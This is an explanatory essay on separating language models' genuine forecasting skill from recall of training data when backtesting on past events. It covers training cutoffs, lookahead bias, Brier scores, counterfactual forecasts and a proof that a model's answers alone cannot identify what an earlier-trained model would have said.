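# Telling forecasting skill from memorization when only a model's answers can be seen

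## How a model can be right about the past without forecasting it

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text to continue whatever text they receive. People increasingly use them to forecast things like elections, share prices and economic figures, and the model returns an answer or a probability. Researchers often test these forecasts by asking about past events and comparing the answers with what happened, but the training text may include what happened. A right answer can then reflect *forecasting skill*, the ability to predict an outcome better than a stated baseline from information available before it occurred. It can also reflect *recall*, producing the outcome because the training text contained it.

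Unemployment figures show how large the difference can be. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the US unemployment rate in each month from January 1990 to February 2025. The model's training text ends in October 2023. Its answers missed the true rate by an average of 0.03 percentage points for the 405 months before that date, and by 0.26 points for the 17 months from October 2023 onwards. The US government publishes the rate to a tenth of a point, so an average miss of 0.03 suggests that most of the earlier answers matched the official figure exactly.

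The prompt named a month and asked what the unemployment rate had been, without giving earlier figures or news, so the 0.03-point error can hardly reflect forecasting skill. The 0.26-point error is a poor measure of skill too. The later answers were 0.20 points too low on average, which is what would happen if the model had repeated the lower rates of 2023, a decent guess because unemployment changes slowly. For the later months, the researchers also told the model, falsely, that its training data ran to the end of 2025, presumably so that it would not decline to answer. With only 17 months on one side, the exact size of the gap is unreliable, but its existence is easier to trust because the same researchers found a similar pattern in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Its average error on unemployment was 0.06 points before its cutoff, and its errors on such rates were about twice as large afterwards.

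### What training leaves in a model

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

P(wₙ | w₁, w₂, …, wₙ₋₁)

At the start of training, the model's probabilities for the next token are useless. At each position in the text, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, or weights (often billions of numbers), to give a higher probability to the token that came next. To produce an answer, the software picks a next token, adds it to the text and repeats.

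Training can store facts in a model even if nobody intends it to. Only one number correctly completes the sentence "The unemployment rate in March 2015 was", and if that number appears in many documents, training makes the model likely to produce it.

The same thing happens with news and its consequences. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) uses Kodak as an example. On July 28, 2020, the company announced a $765 million US government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. Its share price rose by about 318% the next day, and the press wrote about the episode for months. A model trained on this coverage learns about the loan and the surge together. If a researcher later shows it the loan headline and asks which way the share price will go, it will probably answer "up", whether or not it does anything like financial reasoning.

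Later information can help a model answer a test question even if the question never appears in its training text. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) explain that later events both settle the outcome and shape what people write afterwards. Their example is whether some country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. A model whose training text runs into 2024 may never have seen that question, but it has probably seen reports of the recession. Or it may have seen only indirect evidence, such as articles about layoffs that autumn, which shift the probability without giving the answer away. This indirect contamination is harder to notice because the model produces no suspiciously exact figure.

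### The training cutoff

A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which little or none of its training text was written. This date is hard to determine.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tried to find a model's training cutoff from its answers alone. They assembled 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that people could not have answered reliably beforehand, such as who died in a shooting outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. Then they looked for the date at which a model's answers abruptly got worse. For GPT-4o, that date was October 29, 2023, close to OpenAI's stated cutoff. For gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, it was in September 2023, ten months before the date they list as OpenAI's declared cutoff. The answers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got worse in two steps, in February 2023 and December 2024, and were patchy in between. Asking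 a model for its cutoff is not a reliable substitute for this test, since gpt-oss-120b gave its own as September 2021.

*Dated Data* (2024), a study of cutoffs for individual sources such as Wikipedia, found that these cutoffs often differ sharply from a model's advertised cutoff, partly because the dates on web collections do not match the age of the text in them.

A model whose knowledge ends before its published cutoff does little harm to a forecasting test, but one whose knowledge extends past the cutoff does more. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that developers publish cutoffs to warn users about outdated answers, and that a cutoff doesn't guarantee the model has seen nothing later. When they asked GPT-4o about the 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, it answered that there was no public record of one. When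 they told it beforehand that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. They acknowledge that this is only suggestive, because the press was already discussing a November visit in October.

Anthropic publishes two cutoff dates for its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of February 2025, meaning that what the model knows about later events is patchier and less dependable. *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the model's training data. A tester who relied on the February date would wrongly treat an event in April 2025 as unseen.

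A model can also answer a question about a later event correctly without forecasting it. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how training text turns into answers, tested the open model OLMo 2 7B without worked examples in the prompt. The model correctly answered 70 to 76% of questions from its training text and 25 to 48% of questions from after its cutoff. The question sets differ in kind, so the gap is only a rough measure of what training contributed. The model may have answered some of the newer questions correctly from older knowledge alone.

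### Scoring a model on questions already resolved

*Retrospective testing*, or backtesting, means scoring a model on questions whose outcomes the researcher already has. The cleaner alternative is to ask about the future and wait for the outcomes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* for sixteen US economic indicators, including the unemployment rate. For six months, they had four models with web search estimate each figure every hour until its official release. The models' overall accuracy was broadly comparable to that of professional forecasters. The unemployment contrast is therefore evidence that a model can look accurate without using forecasting skill, not that models lack that skill.

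However, as Paleka and colleagues observe, a live test can last months or years, while a retrospective one gives its result at once, which matters to anyone comparing new models as they appear. Old questions are also plentiful. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, drew 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 that had already resolved on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Questions about events after a new model's cutoff are much scarcer. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a June 2026 cutoff for its current models, which leaves about five months of events as of early December 2026.

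When the answers are probabilities, the usual measure is the *Brier score*. For N questions it is

(1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to the event in question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. A forecaster who answers 0.9 ten times and is right nine times averages 0.09.

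A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. If one event in ten happens, a forecaster who answers 0.1 to every question averages 0.09 without reading any of them. Li and colleagues compare each model with the base rate, a constant forecast equal to the share of events that happened. On markets that resolved on or after June 30, 2025, the base rate scored about 0.216. Four Claude models did better, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192, a small but statistically clear improvement. Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did worse than the base rate, scoring 0.234.

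The Claude models' advantage could come from recalling a small fraction of the outcomes. Suppose a model has no forecasting skill and answers with the base rate, except on a random fraction r of the questions, where it recalls the outcome and answers 0 or 1 accordingly. It scores zero on the recalled questions, so its average score is (1 − r) × 0.216. With r set somewhere between about 11% and 15%, it would match the average of any one of the four Claude models, so the averages alone can't show whether the advantage comes from skill or recall.

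The dates give limited, mixed evidence on whether the models recalled these markets' outcomes. Li and colleagues treat every market after June 30, 2025 as past the cutoff of all four Claude models, but they list Claude Sonnet 4.6's cutoff as January 2026, so its training text may have included some of the outcomes. However, the best of the four scores came from Claude Opus 4.1, whose cutoff they estimate at March 2025. If that estimate is right, the result counts against recall as the main explanation.

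Comparing scores before and after the cutoff does not reliably separate memorization from forecasting skill, because a model's legitimate knowledge is more up to date for the period near its cutoff than for later months. Zhang and Stadie found that this difference alone can make a model look contaminated on questions whose outcomes it cannot have seen.

### What the evaluator can see

How far anyone can get beyond the averages depends on how much of the model they can inspect. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) borrows a classification from software testing, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses much the same one. For present purposes it comes to this:

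| Access | What the evaluator gets |
|---|---|
| Answers only (black-box) | Sends prompts and reads the replies |
| Answers with token probabilities (one form of grey-box) | Also sees the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens |
| Full access to weights (white-box) | Can also examine the internal computations and retrain the model |

Each level includes the one above it in the table, since anyone with the weights can compute the token probabilities. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to also being able to inspect every component. Access to the weights does not include the training text, which a developer may or may not publish separately.

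Token probabilities, the middle level of access, show how strongly a model favors its answer. Gao and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B only Kodak's name, its ticker symbol and the date July 29, 2020, and asked whether the share had gone up or down, with "unknown" as a third option. The model put a probability of about 0.9999 on "up". An evaluator with only the answer would have seen "up", which the model could also have produced at a far lower probability. That evaluator could recover part of the missing information, but would have to ask the same question many times and count the replies. Token probabilities also differ from the probabilities that go into a Brier score, which the model writes in its answer as a forecast, such as "0.9", and which anyone can read.

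Many providers withhold token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 164 of 710 working connections (23%) to models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned them. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Google offered them for Gemini 2.5 Pro but withdrew them starting with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and that Anthropic has never offered them for Claude. Without token probabilities, an outside evaluator has to work from a model's answers.

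An evaluator who has only the questions, the model's answers and the outcomes can compute how often the model was right. But the evaluator doesn't know what the same model would have answered if its training text had stopped at the forecast date, and so needs more than observed accuracy to show skill.

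## The forecast one would like to observe

The *counterfactual forecast* is the answer a model would have given if its training text had stopped at the forecast date. Suppose someone had trained the model only on text written up to July 28, 2020, then shown it the headline about Kodak's loan and asked where the share price would go next. Its answer could not have come from reports of the surge.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues define it as follows. Let θ be the parameters of the actual model, trained on everything, and let θₜ be the parameters that the same training procedure would have produced from text available at date t. Let Q be a task set as of date t, including any documents that come with it, all of them from t or earlier. The model gives each possible answer y a score S and returns the answer with the highest score:

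A(Q, θ) = argmaxᵧ S(y; Q, θ)

The observed answer is A(Q, θ) and the counterfactual forecast is A(Q, θₜ). Both use the same task and training method, so any difference between them comes from text written after t. If the software samples answers from the model's probabilities, the same comparison applies to the probability of each answer.

### When later text makes no difference

A task is *future-invariant* if A(Q, θₜ) = A(Q, θ). The observed answer is then the counterfactual forecast, whatever the model has read about later events. To judge whether a task is likely to qualify, Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened after t.

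Copying a revenue figure from a 2007 earnings report usually passes this test. It could fail if, for instance, the company later corrected the figure and the model had seen the corrected version many times.

Rating the tone of a 2007 article about the housing market does not pass the test, because a model trained on text up to 2007 might rate the article as optimistic, while one also trained on text about the 2008 financial crisis might rate it as negative.

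A model can draw on memory even when listing the "risks" in a 2007 earnings call, where executives discuss results with investors. The task looks like simple extraction, but the model has to decide which remarks count as risks, and it has read which of them came true. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan report in *Large Language Models* (2024) that Sarkar and Vafa had Meta's Llama 2 predict companies' risks from earnings calls held between September and November 2019. The model mentioned Covid-19 in over 25% of cases, although the disease was not given that name until February 2020.

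Later text can also change how a model interprets ordinary words. In the early 1900s, *running a program* meant organizing an event, but by the end of the century it meant executing computer code. This example comes from *NoLBERT* (2025), which presents a model trained only on text from 1976 to 1995. If a model misreads an old document for this reason, its answer differs from the counterfactual forecast even though the model has not recalled any outcome.

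The definition compares only answers, not how the model reached them. A model trained up to July 28, 2020 might also have answered "up" after reading the Kodak headline. The task would then count as future-invariant even if the actual model had recalled the surge. That is fine for someone who only wants the earlier model's answer, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the actual model reasoned.

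Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, tested whether a model's ratings of news depend on text written after the news. They trained twelve small models on web text, each with a different yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024. Two models labeled each of 61,290 company headlines as good, bad or neutral for the share price. One had training text that ended before the headline's year, and the other was the 2024 model. The difference between their labels predicted the next day's return, even after the researchers accounted for the earlier model's label. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference was associated with a return 0.264 percentage points higher (t = 10.65).

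They attribute this to lookahead bias, but the test would give a positive result even without it. If two people who know nothing of the future label the same headlines, and each makes some careless mistakes, the second person's labels will add information to the first's, so the difference between them will help predict returns. Comparing two models with the same cutoff would show how much of the 0.264 points comes from such mistakes.

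A simpler comparison uses each set of labels alone to predict returns. The 2024 model's labels predicted a difference of 0.330 percentage points per standard deviation, and the earlier models' labels predicted 0.283. That gap is in the direction lookahead bias would produce, but it is much smaller. In another family of models, ChronoGPT, the difference between labels did not reliably predict returns, but neither did most of the labels themselves.

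Sorting news by topic seems less exposed to later knowledge than rating it. *Interpretable Systematic Risk around the Clock* (2026) used a modern model to sort the news behind sudden stock market moves into six topics, then repeated the sorting with ChronoBERT, a family of models whose first version has a cutoff before 2000. The two agreed about 75% of the time, and the paper concludes that lookahead bias is modest. However, ChronoBERT had learned the task from the modern model's labels, which probably raised the agreement. The disagreements don't measure lookahead bias either. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the modern model agreed with the other methods only about 55% of the time, although its knowledge of later events was the same.

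### Clean input and a contaminated function

In ordinary forecasting research, lookahead bias usually enters through the input data. For example, someone predicting a third-quarter figure might accidentally include fourth-quarter numbers, and can fix the mistake by deleting them. With a language model, the bias can come from training instead. Every word of the housing article dates from 2007, but the model that rates it was also trained on text from 2008 and later, so checking the dates of the input won't reveal the bias.

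Ludwig and colleagues study a different problem, *training leakage*, which arises when the texts in a researcher's test sample were also in the model's training data. Their condition for a valid test is

E[ Σᵣ Dᵣ × ( q(tᵣ | Dᵣ = 1) / q(tᵣ) − 1 ) × ℓᵣ ] = 0

Here Dᵣ is 1 if the researcher sampled text r and 0 otherwise, ℓᵣ is the model's loss on that text, such as its squared error, and tᵣ records whether the training data contained the text. The fraction compares the probability that the training data contained a text, given that the researcher sampled it, with the same probability before knowing which texts were sampled. If sampling makes no difference to this probability, the fraction is 1 and the bias disappears. If sampled texts are more likely to have been in the training data, and the model does better on texts it was trained on, the test overstates the model's accuracy.

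To look for leakage, they gave GPT-4o the first half of 10,000 descriptions of bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016. It completed 344 of them word for word, which is strong evidence that it had trained on them. They also cite its 91.2% accuracy at predicting whether each bill passed the House of Representatives. This is weaker evidence, because only 7.4% of the bills passed and always answering "no" would have been 92.6% accurate.

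A test can be free of training leakage and still fail to recover the counterfactual forecast. Ludwig and colleagues describe a researcher who draws a random sample from a complete collection of economics papers published between 2000 and 2020, and has a model predict each paper's citations from its abstract. The draw doesn't depend on what the model trained on, so the test has no training leakage in their sense, even if the model trained on every paper. The result correctly describes the model's accuracy on the whole collection, but it doesn't show what a model trained up to 2005 would have predicted for a 2005 paper, because the actual model may have read that the paper became famous.

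Keeping the test documents secret doesn't solve this. Suppose a bank wrote an internal memo in 2007 and never released it. No model could have trained on the memo, so there is no training leakage. But a model trained on text about the 2008 crisis may still rate the memo as gloomier than a model trained only on text available in 2007 would have.

### What the model would have said, and how well it will do

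Lopez-Lira and colleagues want to know what the model would have said at the time. Ludwig and colleagues want to know how well the existing model does on a chosen population of texts, which can be texts that nobody has written yet. They treat the model as a fixed function from prompts to answers so that they can avoid assuming how it would behave with other training data.

An economist studying whether investors could have foreseen the 2008 crisis needs the counterfactual forecast, but a company choosing a model for next year's sales forecasts needs to know how well the existing model will do on questions that are still open. The company can ask the model those questions now and score the answers later, without estimating θₜ. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that a model's answers alone cannot determine the counterfactual forecast, but they recommend testing models on events after the models'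 cutoff, because accuracy on those events measures forecasting ability directly.

The two aims are easy to confuse because people often run retrospective tests to predict future performance. But even a perfect record of counterfactual forecasts would be only indirect evidence of future performance. A model trained on data up to 2007 would have had to forecast the events of 2008 without having read about a recent banking crisis, whereas a current model has read about several and can use them when it forecasts next year's events.

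### Between skill and recall

Some knowledge isn't clearly either skill or recall. Suppose a model is asked, as of January 2008, whether the US economy would shrink that year. The model may have memorized what professional forecasters predicted that month. Those predictions were available at the time, so a model trained only up to then could have used them too. Whether using them shows skill depends on the baseline. Repeating the experts' average forecast may beat a guess based on how often recessions occur, but it can't beat the experts' average.

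Journalists write more about forecasters who turn out to be right, so a model trained on their coverage may have memorized mostly the forecasts of economists who predicted the crisis. Those forecasts were all made before the crisis, but which forecasts the model memorized depends on what happened afterwards.

A model may also apply a lesson from an event after the forecast date. Suppose it learned from the 2008 crisis that a bank relying on short-term loans can fail within days, and someone asks it to forecast, as of 2006, whether a small bank will fail. If the training text never mentioned what happened to that bank, the model can't recall the outcome. But a model trained only on text up to 2006 would have had less evidence of this risk, so its answer could differ. The lesson therefore contaminates an estimate of the counterfactual forecast, although applying it to a question about a bank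 in 2027 would be ordinary forecasting skill.

A model often knows an outcome only vaguely. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) describe a model that correctly recalled that Anna Sawai won an Emmy for best drama actress but dated the ceremony a week late. They score recall as 0 if the outcome is wrong, 0.5 if it is right but the supporting details contain clear errors, and 1 if both are right. Under their instructions for checking details, a date that is only days off doesn't count as an error, so the Emmy answer could still score 1.

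Vague knowledge can also change a probability without settling the answer. Suppose the earlier model would have given an event a probability of 0.5, and a faint memory raises the actual model's forecast to 0.7. If the event happens, the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.09. A reader who sees only the 0.7 can't tell how much of it came from memory and how much from reasoning. With the counterfactual forecast as well, the reader could see that later text added 0.2, but some of that increase might come from general lessons rather than memory of the outcome.

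Better recall of past events can even accompany better forecasts of future ones. Bhaskara and colleagues tested four models on 1,300 resolved Polymarket questions and 1,350 open ones. Because the open questions had no outcomes yet, the researchers compared forecasts on them with market prices. A model's forecast tended to be closer to the market price when the model had better recall of the ten most similar past questions. In a further analysis, forecasts were worse when a model recalled the wrong outcomes of similar past events than when it recalled no outcomes. The researchers caution that recall and forecast quality may share a cause, such as how much the training text covered a subject. A market price can also be wrong, so closeness to it is only a rough sign of skill.

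### Memorizing an answer and memorizing a method

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) argue that memorization isn't bad in itself. They compare two students preparing for an exam on game theory. One memorizes that both players will defect in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. The other memorizes the definition of a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Only the second student can solve a game with different payoffs.

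A model that has stored Kodak's share price surge is like the student who memorized one answer, and a model that has learned why some banks fail is more like the student who memorized the definition. The comparison doesn't show whether the knowledge was available at the forecast date, because a rule can work on new cases and still come from events after that date.

Researchers have measured memorization by training models with and without a particular text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the *counterfactual memorization* of a text x as

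mem(x) = E[accuracy on x | trained with x] − E[accuracy on x | trained without x]

where accuracy is the share of the text's tokens that the model predicts correctly, given the tokens before them. For each of three collections of text, they trained 400 small models on random quarters of about two million documents. A news story about a Texas student's suspension scored 0.28. A routine notice about new stock options scored only 0.04, because models that hadn't seen it had seen many nearly identical ones.

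This measure can miss memorization of a well-known outcome. If thousands of articles report who won an election, removing one of them hardly changes what the model learns, so each article may score close to zero even though the model recalls the winner perfectly. The counterfactual forecast also compares models trained with and without some text, but it removes everything written after t rather than a single article.

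Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Memorization Measures and their Implications in Large Language Models*, object to treating all accurate reproduction as memorization. A model can count from 1 to 1,000 without having memorized the sequence. Similarly, if an English speaker and a German speaker both learn a German paragraph by heart, the German speaker relies less on memorization, having been able to guess many of the words anyway. They propose *contextual memorization*, which counts only the improvement over the best prediction the model could make without training on the text:

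score = (L₀ − L) / L₀

Contextual memorization compares L, the model's loss on the text after training on it, with L₀, the lowest loss that a model trained without the text reaches at any point in training. The score is zero until L falls below L₀. Counterfactual memorization, as Ghosh and colleagues apply it, compares the two models at the same point in training, when the loss of the model trained without the text may already have risen above its minimum. Contextual memorization is therefore stricter, and its score is never higher than the counterfactual score. In one of their examples, counterfactual memorization began on the fourth pass through the training data and contextual memorization on the sixth.

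A forecaster who knows February's unemployment rate can usually get close to March's without having seen it. Recall of the March figure would explain only the accuracy beyond what the earlier information allowed.

### Which earlier model?

All of this assumes that there is only one earlier model to compare with. Lopez-Lira and colleagues assume that training on the same text always produces the same parameters. In practice, training usually starts from random parameters and takes the text in random order. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the test accuracy of models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens, varied greatly from run to run, even when the text came in the same order and only the starting parameters differed. The DatedGPT models have the same size and training budget as these models, which is another reason to be cautious about the differences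 between their labels.

van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, found more consistency. They compared fifty training runs of smaller models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, and most runs of the same size developed in much the same way, though a few were outliers. Neither study measured forecasts, so it remains unclear how much a counterfactual forecast would vary.

The cutoff date also leaves open which text the earlier model should be trained on. Removing later text makes the training set smaller, and a developer could accept that, repeat older documents or find more of them. Yan and colleagues trained each yearly model on about 100 billion tokens, so the later ones did not train on more text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) gives some idea of how much the choice of text matters, because it repeated the last tenth of a model's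 training with three separate sets of documents. The resulting models averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 on ten tasks, though their scores on single tasks differed by up to 1.7 points. The three sets came from the same collection, so replacing recent text with older text would probably change the scores more.

Leaving out later text can also make a model less capable. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which presents models with cutoffs as early as 1999, acknowledges that such limits reduce performance. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), however, restricted models with up to 4 billion parameters came close to unrestricted ones such as Google's Gemma 3 4B on common-sense reasoning and language comprehension. Leading commercial models need far more text, and much less of it was online in 1999 than in 2024. For dates that far back, the earlier model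 might therefore differ from the actual one in ability as well as knowledge.

The randomness of training doesn't make the counterfactual forecast meaningless, but it does change what one can ask for. Zhang and colleagues already average over random sets of documents and over the randomness of training. An evaluator could in principle define the counterfactual forecast in the same way, as the average over many training runs and an agreed set of ways to replace the missing text:

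Fₜ(Q) = E[A(Q, θₜ)]

If the answers are probabilities, the result is their average. If they are "up" or "down", coded as 1 and 0, the result is the share of runs that answer "up". When the runs split evenly, there is no single answer that the earlier model would have given, but the 50% share is still well defined. The average Brier score of such models over many questions is also well defined.

The objection also fails for large effects of later text. Llama 3.3 70B answered with near certainty that Kodak's share had gone up, even without the headline. A model trained only on text up to the day before would have had no basis for such confidence, whatever its random starting point. A difference of a few hundredths between an observed forecast and an estimate of the counterfactual one is much harder to interpret, because two training runs on the same earlier text might differ by as much.

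## Why the answers alone cannot settle the question

Outsiders usually can't retrain a commercial model on earlier text, so they try to get the existing model to produce the forecast it would have made with that training. One common method is to add an instruction such as "use only information available before July 29, 2020" and treat the reply as that forecast. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that this method can't recover the counterfactual forecast without further assumptions. How much this result matters in practice depends on what the proof leaves out.

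### The premises

Let A(Q, P, θ) be the answer that the actual model, with parameters θ, gives to task Q when the researcher adds instruction P. As before, A(Q, θ) is the answer without an added instruction, and A(Q, θₜ) is the counterfactual forecast.

The proof starts from the premise that every answer is *reachable*. For each possible answer y, some set of parameters φ(y) would make the model give it:

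A(Q, φ(y)) = y

A large model has billions of adjustable weights, and someone could adjust them enough to make it answer "down" to almost any particular question.

The next premise concerns the instruction. An instruction leaves the parameters as they are but can still change the answer. Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe its effect as if it had swapped the parameters for others:

A(Q, P, θ) = A(Q, T(θ))

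Here T(θ) is a set of parameters that would have produced the same answer with no instruction. Because every answer is reachable, such parameters always exist. The equation therefore describes only the answer, not what happens inside the model.

Finally, the researchers assume nothing about how T(θ) relates to θₜ. The two would be equal if the instruction worked perfectly, but the proof also covers the case where they are unrelated.

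### Two worlds with the same answer

Suppose a researcher shows the model the headline about Kodak's loan, adds the instruction, and gets the answer "up". The proof describes two worlds in which this could happen:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the actual model | θ | θ |
| Effect of the instruction | T(θ) = φ(up) | T(θ) = φ(up) |
| Observed answer | up | up |
| Parameters that training on earlier text would give | θₜ = φ(up) | θₜ = φ(down) |
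| Counterfactual forecast | up | down |

The worlds are *observationally equivalent*: they would produce exactly the same observations. Economists say that data *identify* a quantity if the data, together with the stated assumptions, allow only one value for it. Here the data allow both "up" and "down", so they don't identify the counterfactual forecast.

The instruction may not have worked in World 1, because the two answers can agree by luck even if the actual model recalled the surge in Kodak's share price.

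The same construction works for any number of possible answers. Whatever the model replies, one can describe, for each answer on the list, a world in which the earlier model would have given it. The *identified set*, all the values the data and assumptions leave possible, is then the complete list of answers. Lopez-Lira and colleagues call this *sharp non-identification*. For example, if a researcher asks for an unemployment rate between 0% and 25%, to a tenth of a point, there are 251 possible answers, and a reply of 4.1% rules out none of them as the counterfactual forecast.

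They conclude that the constrained answers provide "zero information" about the counterfactual forecast. The answers don't rule out either forecast, but they can still change how likely each one is. Suppose someone thinks that the actual and earlier models agree on 80% of questions like this one, and initially considers "up" and "down" equally likely for both models. After seeing "up", that person should raise the probability that the earlier model would also have said "up" from 50% to 80%. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the 80% is an assumption about how the two models are related that the proof doesn't make.

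### Asking many times and in many ways

A model that samples its answers may say "up" on one try and "down" on the next, so a researcher could ask repeatedly and count. The quantity to recover is then the probability that the earlier model would have given to each answer. Language models compute such probabilities from a score z for each possible answer:

G(y) = exp(z(y)) / Σ exp(z(y′))

The sum runs over all the possible answers y′. With the right scores, this formula can produce any mix of probabilities, except that it can only approach 0 and 1. For example, if the score for "up" is about 0.85 higher than the score for "down", the model answers "up" 70% of the time. The actual model's behavior is therefore consistent with an earlier model that would have said "up" 70% of the time, and also with one that would have said it 20% of the time.

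So even the exact probabilities behind the answers would not identify the counterfactual forecast, and a finite sample of answers reveals less than those probabilities do. An evaluator who can see token probabilities faces the same problem as one who sees only text.

Varying the prompts doesn't help either, even if the researcher chooses each one based on earlier replies. Every reply comes from θ, and θ is the same in both worlds, so the whole exchange would be the same. Lopez-Lira and colleagues extend the argument to models retrained to forget.

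### Wrong answers are ambiguous too

A wrong answer does not rule out memorization, because a model can use text written after the forecast date and still get the answer wrong.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest one way this could happen. Suppose a researcher asks, as of early 2007, whether a large US investment bank will fail within two years, and the model answers "no". This may be a genuine but mistaken forecast. Or the model may have learned from histories of the crisis that most people at the time didn't expect such a failure, and answered "no" because a typical analyst in 2007 would have. In that case, the answer depends on text written after the crisis. A model trained only on text up to early 2007 might have given more weight to the few people who were worried.

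A model's memory can also be wrong. Bhaskara and colleagues told four models to name the outcome of a past event only if they truly remembered it, and otherwise to leave that field empty. The models still sometimes named the wrong outcome. When they did, their probability forecasts were less confident than when they recalled the right outcome, but their Brier scores were far worse. An earlier model with no memory of the event might have made a better forecast.

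A poor score on past events therefore doesn't show that a model lacks forecasting skill. A researcher who uses historical questions to document language models' biases could be measuring how well the models imitate the mistakes people made at the time.

### How independent are the two models?

The main objection to the proof is that its result depends on assuming almost nothing. World 2 needs an earlier model that answers "down", and the proof shows only that parameters for such a model exist. But θₜ has to be what the same training procedure would have produced from text that also makes up much of the actual model's training set, and the proof doesn't show that this training could have produced a model that answers "down".

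Suppose a researcher asks, as of June 2015, whether the United States will still have fifty states a week later, and the model says "yes". According to the sharp result, the earlier model might have said "no". This follows from the premises, but nobody would believe it about a competent model, because text from before June 2015 contains overwhelming evidence for "yes".

The objection is much weaker for Kodak. The company had gone bankrupt in 2012, and a model that had read years of gloomy coverage might have taken a large government loan as a bad sign. Reports of the surge would then have changed its answer from "down" to "up". This version of World 2 needs only ordinary training on ordinary news. The objection therefore refutes the claim that every answer is always a serious possibility, but questions whose outcomes surprised people remain ambiguous. Those are often the questions on which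 a correct forecast would be most impressive.

Researchers who train both models themselves can measure how similar the two are. Yan and colleagues repeated their headline test with PIT-4B, another family of models with different cutoffs. A one-standard-deviation difference in the earlier models' labels predicted a difference of 0.296 percentage points in the next day's return, compared with 0.327 points for the latest model's labels. The earlier models had about 90% of the latest one's predictive strength. For a fine-tuned version, the figures were 0.059 and 0.097 points, a ratio of about 61%. These are averages over many headlines, and two models can have similar averages but differ on many individual companies.

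A model's general ability is an even weaker guide to its individual answers. A reader can't predict from the benchmark scores in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* how those models would have answered a question about Kodak.

An experiment with a toy language suggests how differently similar models can behave. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained small models on strings such as "aabb", which follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no "a" comes after a "b". They then gave the models openings that already broke the ordering rule, such as "abaa", and checked whether the completed strings had equal numbers of each letter. With ordinary training, 43.7% did, averaged over twenty runs. The researchers also trained one model with extra data that encouraged this behavior and another with data that discouraged it. All three models did equally well on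 normal strings, but they balanced the letters at very different rates on the broken ones.

Similar performance on ordinary text therefore can't guarantee that two models will agree on an unusual request, such as, presumably, pretending not to know about the last ten years. But the 43.7% also supports the objection. The models never balanced the letters on these openings before training, and ordinary training made them do it fairly often, although nothing in the training objective rewarded it. Training procedures have their own biases, which make some values of θₜ much more likely than others, and the proof ignores this.

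### The reply that nobody can check

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that nobody can verify that the instruction works, i.e. that T(θ) = θₜ, without seeing the model's internal computations, because later knowledge might affect the answer in ways that don't show. This is their reply to a bolder form of the objection, which is that we should just assume the instruction works.

That is a good reply to someone who assumes the instruction works perfectly, but it is less convincing against a weaker assumption, such as that the two models would agree on most questions of a certain kind. Researchers could get some evidence for the weaker assumption by training pairs of smaller models, though they would still have to assume that large commercial models behave similarly.

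The reply also overstates the value of seeing inside the model. Both worlds in the proof have the same θ, so inspecting every weight would not distinguish them. Inspection might reveal that the model had recalled the surge, but working out how the earlier model would have answered requires knowing how training turns text into parameters.

A developer is in a better position to find out. *MAGIC* (2025) presents a method for estimating how a particular model's predictions would change if some of its training data had been left out, and the estimates are accurate when the omitted data are chosen at random. The method might do worse when the omitted data are everything written after a certain date, because that is a different kind of change and usually a much bigger one. A developer could still try it, or train a new model on only the earlier data, but an outsider with black-box access can do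 neither.

### Bounds without assumptions

Economists have well-developed methods for handling quantities that data can't determine. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. Determining the counterfactual forecast is an identification problem, so collecting more of the model's answers would not solve it.

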